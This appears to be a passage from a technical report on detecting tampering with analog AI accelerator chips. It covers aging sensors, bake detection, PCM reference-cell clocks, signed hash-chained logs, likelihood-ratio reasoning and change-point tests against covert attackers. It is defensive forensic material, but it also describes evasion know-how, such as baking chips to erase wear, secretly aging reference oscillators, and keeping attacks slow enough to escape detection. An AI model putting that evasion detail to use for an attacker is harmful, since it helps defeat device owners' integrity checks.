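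In simulations of five sensor pairs over seven years, this lowered the average false-alarm rate from 27.5% to 4.4% and the missed-alarm rate from 17.8% to 5.2%. A second version, which also fed earlier readings into a simple statistical model, lowered the missed-alarm rate to 2.8% but had a slightly higher false-alarm rate of 4.7%. Errors still rose in some months because a difference measured at one temperature and voltage doesn't hold exactly at others.

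Recalibrating a crossbar while it is hot can turn the effect of the heat into a lasting error. The two-sensor method is less prone to this because an attack in progress during the monthly reading affects both delay sensors, so most of its effect cancels out of the stored difference.

Anik and colleagues also built eight sensors on an FPGA beside an encryption circuit. The circuit failed when the clock ran above 86 MHz, and all eight sensors gave nearly the same reading at that point. The test varied only the clock speed, so the evidence that the correction works on old sensors still comes from simulation. Their threat model leaves out fast, focused laser attacks.

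### Detecting attempts to erase wear

Transistors recover faster when they are hot. A dishonest dealer can use heat to make a used chip look new, and an attacker could use it to hide deliberate wear. Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues address this problem in *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*. All six work at imec, a research institute in Leuven, Belgium, and one is also at the city's university, KU Leuven.

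Their monitor has two sets of ring oscillators. The first set is new when the chip leaves the factory and wears along with it. The manufacturer wears out the second set in advance and then disconnects it from the supply that powers the chip, so in normal service it recovers slowly and cannot wear further. Baking the chip makes the first set look new, but it also removes wear that the second set should still have.

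*Tamper-Aware Age Sensor*, a patent application published in 2025, describes how to choose and protect the second set. The set's initial wear must exceed the normal differences between chips plus the recovery expected over the chip's life. A blown fuse then permanently cuts the power supply, so nobody can restore wear that was removed by baking the chip.

Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues built the oscillators on a 28-nanometer chip that normally runs at 0.9 V. They stressed them at 1.8 to 2.4 V for a total of 3,000 seconds. At 2.4 V, oscillators that kept running slowed by about 40%. Others, which the researchers held still under voltage, slowed by about 30%. The team then let the oscillators rest and baked them in stages. The table shows how much of the slowdown at 2.4 V remained after each stage:

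| Stage | Held still during stress | Running during stress |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours at 25 °C | 81% | 89% |
| Then 12 hours at 200 °C | 22% | 25% |
| Then another 24 hours at 200 °C | 18% | 20% |
| Then 72 hours at 300 °C | 10% | 3% |

Baking can therefore erase most of the wear that an age sensor depends on. The extra 24 hours at 200 °C made little difference, so it should be easier to tell that someone baked a chip than how long they baked it. Oscillators stressed at only 1.8 V recovered almost completely at 200 °C and ran slightly faster than new after the final stage. Heavy initial wear makes baking easier to detect because its disappearance is easy to notice.

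### Separating time from voltage and temperature

The two kinds of stress in the table could also help show how a chip aged. An oscillator held still ages through BTI alone, while a running one also suffers hot carrier injection. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues describe the slowdown of each as

slowdown = A tⁿ Vᵐ

where t is the time under stress and V the voltage. The constants A, n and m differ between the two oscillators. One oscillator can't show whether a large slowdown came from long use or high voltage, but two can if their constants differ enough.

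Suppose a 10% higher voltage doubles the slowdown of both oscillators, and n is 1/6 for the first oscillator and 1/2 for the second. If the first oscillator has slowed twice as much as expected, the cause could be 10% too much voltage or 64 times as much use. The extra voltage would also double the second oscillator's expected slowdown, while the extra use would multiply it by eight.

The same reasoning can separate the duration of a bake from its temperature. BTI damage recovers faster than hot-carrier damage at room temperature, but the measurements show the reverse after a bake at 300 °C. A monitor could in principle compare two worn oscillators and find the combination of time and temperature that explains both readings.

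In practice, the constants are still too similar. At the lower test voltages, n was almost the same for both kinds of oscillator, and the gap may be no larger at normal voltage. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues suggest increasing the running oscillator's hot-carrier damage by making it drive a heavier electrical load. They measured the oscillators but did not build the complete monitor, and they extrapolated from less than an hour of extreme stress to years of normal use. Their results better support using the oscillators to detect baking than using them to reconstruct the chip's history.

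*An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* had already separated hot-carrier damage from BTI on a 65-nanometer chip, using a pair of stressed oscillators. *An In-Depth Study of Ring Oscillator Reliability under Accelerated Degradation and Annealing* added on-chip heaters for such experiments, and *Demonstration of Chip Overclock Detection by Employing Tamper-Aware Odometer Technology* (2024) applied the monitor to chips run faster than their specification allows. de los Santos-Prieto, Diaz Fortuny and colleagues (2025) propose a single type of oscillator circuit that responds to several kinds of wear, so that each kind would not need its own circuit.

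### What these sensors say about memory cells

None of these studies reports testing a sensor beside ReRAM or PCM cells, or in an AI accelerator. A transistor sensor can show that a crossbar's surroundings were hot or that its supply voltage was abnormal, but it can't show what happened to the weights. If an analog chip spends a year in a drawer, its oscillators hardly age because they have no power, but a typical PCM cell loses about half its conductance, according to the drift law. Repeated writing can also wear out a memory cell while the nearest oscillator ages normally.

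Baking is an exception because it should affect both the memory cells and the transistors. The PCM alloy GST crystallizes quickly near 150 °C, so a bake at 200 °C would erase the weights as well as most of the transistor wear. Whoever baked the chip would have to reprogram it before it could work again. The effect on ReRAM is harder to predict because it depends on the material and its energy barriers.

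Reference cells would give more direct evidence. The chip programs these extra cells to known conductances along with the weights but doesn't use them in the network's calculations. A reference column in the crossbar would share its rows with the weights, so it would receive the same input voltages and roughly the same heat. A second group of reference cells could stay disconnected except during checks. Comparing the two groups might separate the effects of reading the cells from the effects of aging over time.

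PCM reference cells could also act as a rough clock. Turning the drift law around gives the time since programming:

t = t0 (G0/G)^(1/v)

With the first reading at 25 seconds and v = 0.05, a cell that has lost half its conductance is about 303 days old. The exponent 1/v is 20, so a 1% error in the conductance changes the estimated time by about 22%. Averaging 100 cells would reduce independent read noise from 2% to 0.2%, and the resulting error in time to about 4%. Slow noise, temperature and uncertainty about v would all add to this error.

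ReRAM would make a much worse clock. In IBM's drift model, the average conductance shift grows by only 0.7 µS between the first day and the tenth year, which is less than the spread between individual cells. Even with 100 cells, an age estimate of ten years could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

A PCM clock could reveal secret reprogramming. After a year in service, the reference cells hardly drift from one day to the next. If someone rewrites the weights but leaves the reference cells alone, the weights start drifting quickly again. This mismatch would reveal the rewrite even if it was missing from the log. Rewriting the reference cells too would remove the mismatch but reset the clock, so the cells would look newer than they should be according to the owner's records.

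Reference cells can't detect every attack. An attacker who changes a few chosen weights may never affect the reference cells, and cells that the chip never writes to don't record write wear.

### Protecting the sensors and their log

An attacker who knows about a sensor may try to disable it first. In the 2021 study, Anik and colleagues note that analog sensors are easy to recognize under a microscope, whereas a delay sensor consists of the same standard gates as the logic around it. Designers can hide several delay sensors among the circuits they protect, and each additional one makes an undetected attack harder. The 2020 study explains why the risk of an attack can't be calculated like the risk of an accident. An accident that requires three independent failures with probabilities of 10%, 1% and 1% should happen once in 100,000 cases. An attacker prepares each step on purpose, so multiplying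 the probabilities greatly understates the risk.

The rarely used twins need protection too. In the frequency example, if someone secretly ran the twin until it had also slowed by 2%, the ratio would return to 0.995 and the worn chip would look new. The patent application mentions this weakness and describes a sensor that can work without a reference oscillator.

Software usually sets a delay sensor's alarm limits, because the right limits differ between chips and power-saving modes. Anyone who can change those settings can silence the alarm. The readings also have to stay private, because a sensor beside an encryption circuit responds to the circuit's power use, which can help an attacker work out the secret key. Anik and colleagues therefore want only privileged software to have access. This keeps out an ordinary tenant but doesn't stop an attacker who controls the operating system.

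The log needs protection for the same reason. Alnuayri and colleagues store the first readings of their oscillators with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Any later change to the readings makes the signature invalid. Their study does not cover the security of the memory.

A signature on each entry doesn't prevent someone from deleting entries or replacing the whole log with an older, validly signed copy. One remedy is to number the entries and include in each a hash of the one before. If someone alters or removes entry 57, the hash in entry 58 no longer matches. The owner also has to keep the latest number and hash outside the device, because otherwise an attacker could delete the most recent entries without causing a mismatch. If the signing key is in the device and the attacker can use it, even a validly signed entry may be false.

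Physical sensors provide a separate check on such a log. Deleting entries doesn't reverse an oscillator's wear, and baking the oscillator would also change the set of oscillators that the manufacturer wore out in advance. That set can record a bake even when the chip has no power and its log is empty. But the published tests included no temperatures between 25 and 200 °C, so it is unclear whether the monitor would register the milder heat of an attack like PHANTOM.

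## Separating manipulation from wear in a device's record

An investigator with a damaged chip and a record of its life must decide whether the chip wore out or somebody interfered with it. Almost all findings are possible in either case, so the investigator needs to know how much more often a finding occurs in attacked devices than in worn ones.

### Likelihood ratios and base rates

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

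LR = P(finding | attack) / P(finding | wear)

The top line is the probability of the finding if someone attacked the device, and the bottom line is its probability if the device only wore. A ratio of 1 means that the finding doesn't help at all. The ratio updates the odds that the investigator started with:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × LR

The starting odds that a faulty device was attacked come from the base rate, which is the share of attacks among similar cases. Suppose attacks cause 1 in 10,000 device faults, and a certain clue occurs in 90% of attacked devices and 1% of worn ones, giving a likelihood ratio of 90. Among a million faulty devices, the clue would occur in 90 attacked ones and about 10,000 worn ones, so there is still less than a 1% chance that a device with the clue was attacked.

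### A worked example

Suppose a chip has 20 faulty weights. Its designers ranked all the weights by sensitivity in advance and marked the top 1% as critical. Four of the 20 faulty weights turn out to be critical, while chance alone would give an average of 0.2. If natural faults strike weights independently and at random, the probability of four or more critical ones is

P(X ≥ 4) = Σ_{k=4}^{20} C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k) ≈ 0.00004

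where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k weights out of 20. That is about 1 in 23,000. If 90% of attacks would produce such a pattern, the likelihood ratio is about 21,000. The conclusion still depends on the base rate:

| Share of attacks among such cases | Probability of an attack after this finding |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 68% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2% |

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the damage is natural is 32%, not 0.00004.

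The result depends even more on the assumption that natural faults are independent. A broken row driver can damage several neighboring cells at once, and critical weights may be neighbors too. Suppose the 20 faults are five groups of four adjacent cells, and each group is either entirely critical or not critical at all. One critical group is then enough to produce the pattern, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. The likelihood ratio falls from 21,000 to 18, and the probability of an attack from 68% to 0.2%.

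Even a small doubt about whether the faults are independent greatly changes the estimated probability of an attack. If only 1% of worn chips have clustered faults like these, that probability is about 14%. Those chips would account for over 90% of the worn chips that show the pattern. Before calculating anything, the investigator should therefore check whether the four critical cells share a row, column, driver or converter.

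The 90% figure is also uncertain, because an attacker who expects this test can spread the damage more evenly. If only 5% of attacks produced the pattern, the probability that a device showing it had been attacked would be about 10% instead of 68%.

The investigator also has to choose the pattern before looking at the faults. Someone who tries 50 unrelated patterns, each with a 1% chance of appearing in a worn chip, has a 39% chance of finding at least one.

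### Clues and the natural causes that imitate them

An attacker controls a fault's timing, location and intensity, according to *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020). Each of these choices can leave a clue, but natural causes can leave similar ones:

| Clue | Why it suggests an attack | Natural cause that imitates it |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt onset | Drift and most wear are gradual | A power surge, or slow wear that finally uses up the guardband |
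| Excess rate of wear | Someone may have added stress | A hot location, a heavy workload or a weak batch |
| Unusual location | An attacker can choose a target | A defective driver or a local hot spot |
| Timing that matches a workload | A program may be causing the faults | A harmless program that heats the chip or uses a weak circuit |
| Recovery | The fault ends when the attack ends | Cooling, or the partial recovery of rested transistors |
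| Difference from sister devices | Similar chips with similar use should age alike | Manufacturing variation, or a warmer installation |
| Concentration on important weights | Attackers look for the most harmful targets | A clustered fault in an important part of the network |

The timing of faults is most useful when the workload log is complete. A program that causes faults has to run on the target's own hardware, so a complete log should include it, but a laser or an external voltage source may not appear in the log. Suppose a tenant's program runs 10% of the time, and six of a chip's eight faults occur while it is running. If natural faults were equally likely at any time, the chance of six or more occurring during those runs would be about 1 in 43,000. But if the program heats the chip so much that half of all natural faults occur while it runs, the chance is 14%.

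A harmless program can also expose a manufacturing defect. Gomony and colleagues describe ReRAM chips that work either as ordinary memory or as logic circuits, and some of the chips' faults appear in only one mode. For example, a logical OR operation may flip a cell that passes every ordinary memory test. To check for such a defect, the investigator could run the suspicious program on another chip of the same design, and run a different program with the same power use on the damaged chip.

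The location of shifted cells is also ambiguous evidence of manipulation. Ahmed and Tahoori note that the current used to read or write one memristor can disturb others on the same column wire, so a column of shifted cells can result from normal use. In crossbars without a transistor at each cell, current also leaks through unintended routes called sneak paths. *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (Lillis, Cohen Hoffing and Burleson, 2023) cites early work that found it hard to tell these leaks from the effects of a hidden Trojan.

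A chip's own defenses can cause damage that looks like an attack. One proposal that Lillis and colleagues describe relies on the fact that repeated reading gradually degrades stored values. A thief trying to copy the network by collecting its answers would wear out the weights before finishing, but an honest owner who uses the chip heavily might wear them out too. Another defense erases the stored data as soon as a sensor detects tampering, so a false alarm could wipe a healthy chip.

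Recovery narrows down the physical mechanism but provides little evidence of who was responsible. The way a cell recovers can still be informative when compared with the device's log. Ahmed and Tahoori point out that repeated writing can make ReRAM cells slow to accept new values. If many cells respond slowly but the log contains few writes, either the log is incomplete or the cells were weak from the start.

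A harmful fault is stronger evidence of an attack when a smaller share of possible faults are harmful. *Silent Blindness* reports that in one simulated tree-based malware detector, 3.9% of 3,910 possible faults let much more malware through. In a simulated detector that calculates a weighted sum, 28% of 25 possible faults had that effect. If natural faults are equally likely at every site and an attacker always picks a harmful one, a single harmful fault has a likelihood ratio of about 26 in favor of an attack in the first detector and 3.6 in the second.

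Harmful faults are also the ones that owners notice. In the example of 20 faulty weights, suppose an owner examines a chip only after at least three critical weights have failed. About 4% of the worn chips examined would have four or more critical faults, compared with 0.004% of all worn chips with 20 faults. The likelihood ratio is then at most 24. The base rate and the two probabilities in the likelihood ratio must therefore refer to the same group of devices.

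An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent under each explanation. If abrupt onset and an unusual location each have a ratio of 30, multiplying them gives 900. But if the two clues always occur together, whether the cause is manipulation or wear, the second clue adds nothing and the combined ratio is still 30.

### The limit on any test

Some attacks resemble natural aging so closely that no analysis of the record can reliably separate them. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how different the two sets of possible records are. Any alarm rule picks out certain records as suspicious. The probability of those records under attack is the detection rate, and their probability under natural aging is the false-alarm rate. TV is the largest difference between the two rates that any rule can achieve, so

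detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV

This limit applies to both a simple threshold and a neural network trained on the records. If TV is 0, no test is better than raising alarms at random, while at a TV of 1 a test can perfectly separate manipulation from wear.

Suppose the drift exponent of PCM cells varies naturally in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, and an attack raises it by 0.005. The change would cost a cell an extra 7% of its conductance in a year. The owner allows false alarms in 1% of tests. These are the best possible results:

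| What the owner measures | TV | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One cell | 0.20 | 3% |
| 100 independent cells | 0.99 | Over 99% |
| 100 cells, with natural variation between chips | 0.38 | 9% |
| 1 million cells, with natural variation between chips | 0.38 | 9% |

Averaging over 100 independent cells reduces the natural variation in the exponent from 0.01 to 0.001, so a shift of 0.005 is easy to detect. The last two rows assume that the average exponent also varies from chip to chip with a standard deviation of 0.005, perhaps because of small differences in the alloy. All the cells on a chip share this deviation, so measuring more cells doesn't average it out.

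A better comparison can improve detection when measuring more cells can't. If the attack affected only part of the chip, the owner could compare 100 cells there with 100 cells elsewhere. The deviation shared by both groups cancels out, and the detection rate rises to about 89%. If the attack affected every cell, the owner would need an earlier measurement of the same chip.

Adding independent information, such as temperature readings or a write log, can increase the TV, but processing the existing data cannot, and often reduces it. A record of only "pass" or "fail" is therefore less useful than one with the original readings. Automatic repair can also destroy evidence, as recalibration can. For example, the monitor by Rahaman and colleagues identifies the layers whose activity has changed most, then moves abnormal weights toward their layer's healthy average.

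A high detection rate does not by itself show that damage was deliberate. If 1% of unattacked devices set off the alarm, an alarm alone multiplies the odds of an attack by at most 100. So if 1 in 10,000 devices has been attacked, the probability of an attack after an alarm is only about 1%, even for the test that detects over 99% of attacks. A reading far beyond the alarm threshold can be stronger evidence, so the investigator should use the reading itself and not only the alarm.

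### Finding when the change began

If a device takes regular readings, a change-point test can detect when they began to differ from the healthy pattern. The standard method is the cumulative sum (CuSum) test. After each reading x_k, it updates a running total:

C_k = max(0, C_{k−1} + ln(q₁(x_k) / q₀(x_k)))

Here q₀ is the distribution of readings from a healthy device, and q₁ is the distribution after a change. Each reading adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, q₁/q₀, to a running total. Healthy readings tend to pull the total back to zero, while readings after a change tend to push it up. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. The last time the total was zero gives an estimate of when the change began.

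A smaller change takes much longer to detect. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve and their average shifts by μ standard deviations. After the change, each reading adds D = μ²/2 to the total on average, so halving the shift makes each reading a quarter as informative. If γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, then

γD ≈ e^h − h − 1

average delay × D ≈ e^(−h) + h − 1

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, prove that these approximations become exact when an attacker makes the shift ever smaller as γ grows. For one reading a day and a false alarm every 10,000 days (27 years) on average, they give:

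| Shift, in standard deviations | Average delay before the alarm | Total harm (shift × delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 days | 15 |
| 0.5 | 49 days | 25 |
| 0.1 | About 600 days | 61 |
| 0.03 | About 2,600 days | 77 |
| 0.01 | About 5,600 days | 56 |

The last column assumes that daily harm is proportional to the shift. On that assumption, an attacker who makes a smaller shift can do more total harm, up to a point. Ramtin and colleagues call an attacker "covert" if the detection delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. For a change in the average, the shift must be at most roughly 1/√γ standard deviations, or 0.01 in this example. They also find that, for a general measure of harm, total harm grows fastest around the boundary between detectable and covert attacks.

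These delays are optimistic for the owner of an analog chip because they assume that the owner knows how large the shift will be and that successive readings are independent. In real cells, slow noise makes successive readings correlated, and natural drift moves the average reading of a healthy cell. The owner would have to subtract the expected drift and allow for the noise, and both corrections add uncertainty.

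Recalibration can hide a slow attack from such a test. Suppose an attack makes every cell in a year-old PCM chip lose an extra 1% of its conductance each month, and the chip rescales its outputs monthly. The outputs never fall much more than 1% below normal, so a test of the outputs alone may never raise an alarm. But the correction factor still reflects the cumulative loss. Over the second year, natural drift with an exponent of 0.05 would raise the factor by 3.5%, while drift and the attack together would raise it by about 17%. The owner should therefore apply the CuSum test to the difference between the actual and expected factors, and shouldn't reset the running total at each recalibration.

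Knowing when the degradation started helps an investigator search for a cause. The date could match a technician's visit, a new tenant or a software update, but also the day a fan failed. In a slow attack, the estimated date may be months off, and many innocent events would fall within that period.

### Comparing sister devices

Owners with many similar devices can measure how much healthy ones differ, such as whether the average drift exponent really varies by 0.005 between chips. Without such data, an owner can only guess the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

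A large fleet will also contain some extreme devices by chance. Among 10,000 healthy devices whose wear follows a bell curve, about one should lie more than 3.7 standard deviations above the average, so finding one in a search of the whole fleet is unremarkable. The same reading would be much stronger evidence of manipulation if the owner already suspected that device for another reason.

Chips from one batch can also share the same sabotage, such as the thinned layer described in *ARMOR-IMC*. Comparing them with chips from another factory might reveal a difference, but a legitimate change in materials or equipment could cause one too.

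Devices of the same age in years may have worn by very different amounts. *On the Effect of Aging in Detecting Hardware Trojan Horses* (Karimi, Danger and Guilley, 2018) proposes a way to account for this when checking a used encryption chip for a Trojan. Each chip contains a ring oscillator. Testers measure how much the suspect chip's oscillator has slowed, heat a new, genuine chip until its oscillator has slowed by the same proportion, and then compare the two chips' power use. In simulations, recognizing the Trojan took about 30% fewer measurements when the chips were 20 weeks old than when they were new.

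Comparing a suspect chip with a reference chip of equal wear makes sense when looking for an added circuit, but it would hide deliberate wear. A chip that someone aged in eight months would look normal next to a genuine chip heated to the same level of wear. The investigator would instead need a sister device with the same time in service and a similar workload. A chip matched by total wear would still be useful for checking where the wear is. If the oscillators agree but one path is far slower in the suspect chip, general aging doesn't explain the difference.

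### Aging a chip as a test

An investigator can also deliberately stress a chip and study its errors. Surabhi, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging*, simulated this for encryption circuits in 45-nanometer technology. They aged the circuits to several levels and, at each level, ran them too fast for slow signals to arrive in time, which caused errors in the output bits. A hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit added to the chip, changes some of the signal delays and therefore the pattern of errors, even while it is inactive.

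The researchers trained a classifier only on simulated errors from the untampered design, so the method needs no genuine chip for comparison. For a Trojan that took up 0.75% of the circuit, the test caught every tampered sample and raised false alarms on about 1% of clean samples. Combining three inputs reduced false alarms to 0.09%. When the researchers ran the circuit too fast without aging it, the test missed about 74% of the tampered samples.

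Detecting a smaller Trojan, at 0.22% of the circuit, required more data. The test still missed none of the tampered samples, but it raised false alarms on 10.5% of clean samples when the classifier used one group of five inputs. With 16 groups, the false alarm rate fell to 0.5%. The results were similar when the simulation included manufacturing differences that changed delays by up to 17%.

Sarmadi and colleagues describe a faster version that relies on short-term aging, the slowdown that appears when a recently stressed chip switches to a low voltage. They report that this method has detected Trojans in 14-nanometer circuits with over 95% accuracy, again by comparing them with a simulated clean design. It can also help estimate a chip's age and identify recycled chips.

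An added circuit is good evidence of manipulation because aging doesn't create logic gates, but the investigator still has to rule out an authorized design change. Neither version of the test is designed to determine whether someone accelerated a chip's earlier wear. The test might expose rewired adders like those of Heidary and Joardar, which should slow faster than the original design under controlled stress, though the studies of the test didn't include such adders. Controlled aging also adds wear to a suspect chip, so the investigator should record its existing wear first and, where possible, age a sister chip instead.

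### Devices without a reference copy

The total variation (TV) limit also measures how much detection depends on having a reference copy. Suppose an attacker raises one cell's conductance by 3 µS. With a saved reading and an uncertainty of 1 µS, the TV is 0.87. Without that reading, the investigator knows only that the original weight was somewhere in the cell's range. If every value between 16 and 100 µS was equally likely, the TV is only 3/84, or about 0.04, and the shifted value would look like an ordinary weight.

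The investigator can still look for a partial rewrite, even in a chip without reference cells, because recently programmed PCM cells drift faster than older ones. Over the next 30 days, cells programmed a year ago should lose about 0.4% of their conductance, while cells programmed 50 days ago should lose about 2.3%. With 100 cells in each group and independent read noise of 2% per cell, the investigator could easily tell the two groups apart. The comparison wouldn't show the old values or who ordered the rewrite, which could have been routine maintenance.

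If a device will have no list of intended weights, its owner can prepare another kind of reference in advance. Lillis and colleagues describe a method that trains a network to respond in a known way to inputs carrying a watermark. The network learns these responses so closely that later faults are likely to disturb them, so the owner can test for faults by occasionally adding the watermark to ordinary inputs. A wrong response means the network has probably changed, but it doesn't show whether the cause was an attack or aging.

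A reference record is useful only if it belongs to the chip being examined. A physically unclonable function can help confirm this by deriving a kind of fingerprint from random manufacturing differences. Lillis and colleagues caution that some memristor-based fingerprints can be read by probing the array, and they consider tamper detection in such chips a fairly open problem.

Old data may leave traces in digital parts of the chip. Sorrentino and colleagues mention attacks that exploit such traces and aging effects in on-chip memory. An investigator might use the same effects to recover some overwritten values, although this would be much less reliable than reading a saved copy.

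### Evidence from real devices

No known published trial has attacked some analog AI chips, let others age naturally and tested whether investigators could tell them apart. The closest experiments cited here are the simulations of hidden circuits in digital encryption chips. Lillis and colleagues cite researchers who call for new accuracy measures to separate harmless errors from malicious ones.

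A convincing trial would compare chips with similar total damage, because otherwise investigators could label the worst chips as attacked. It would need faults from ordinary service as well as from laboratory ovens, since heating every chip evenly might remove the clusters of faults and local hot spots that imitate an attack. The people analyzing the records shouldn't know which chips were attacked, and the trial should include kinds of attack they didn't use to develop their test.

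Such a trial would also need many healthy chips. If a test raises no false alarms on 300 independent, naturally aged chips, its true false-alarm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate as low as the worked example's 1 in 23,000 would take about 70,000 chips with no false alarms.
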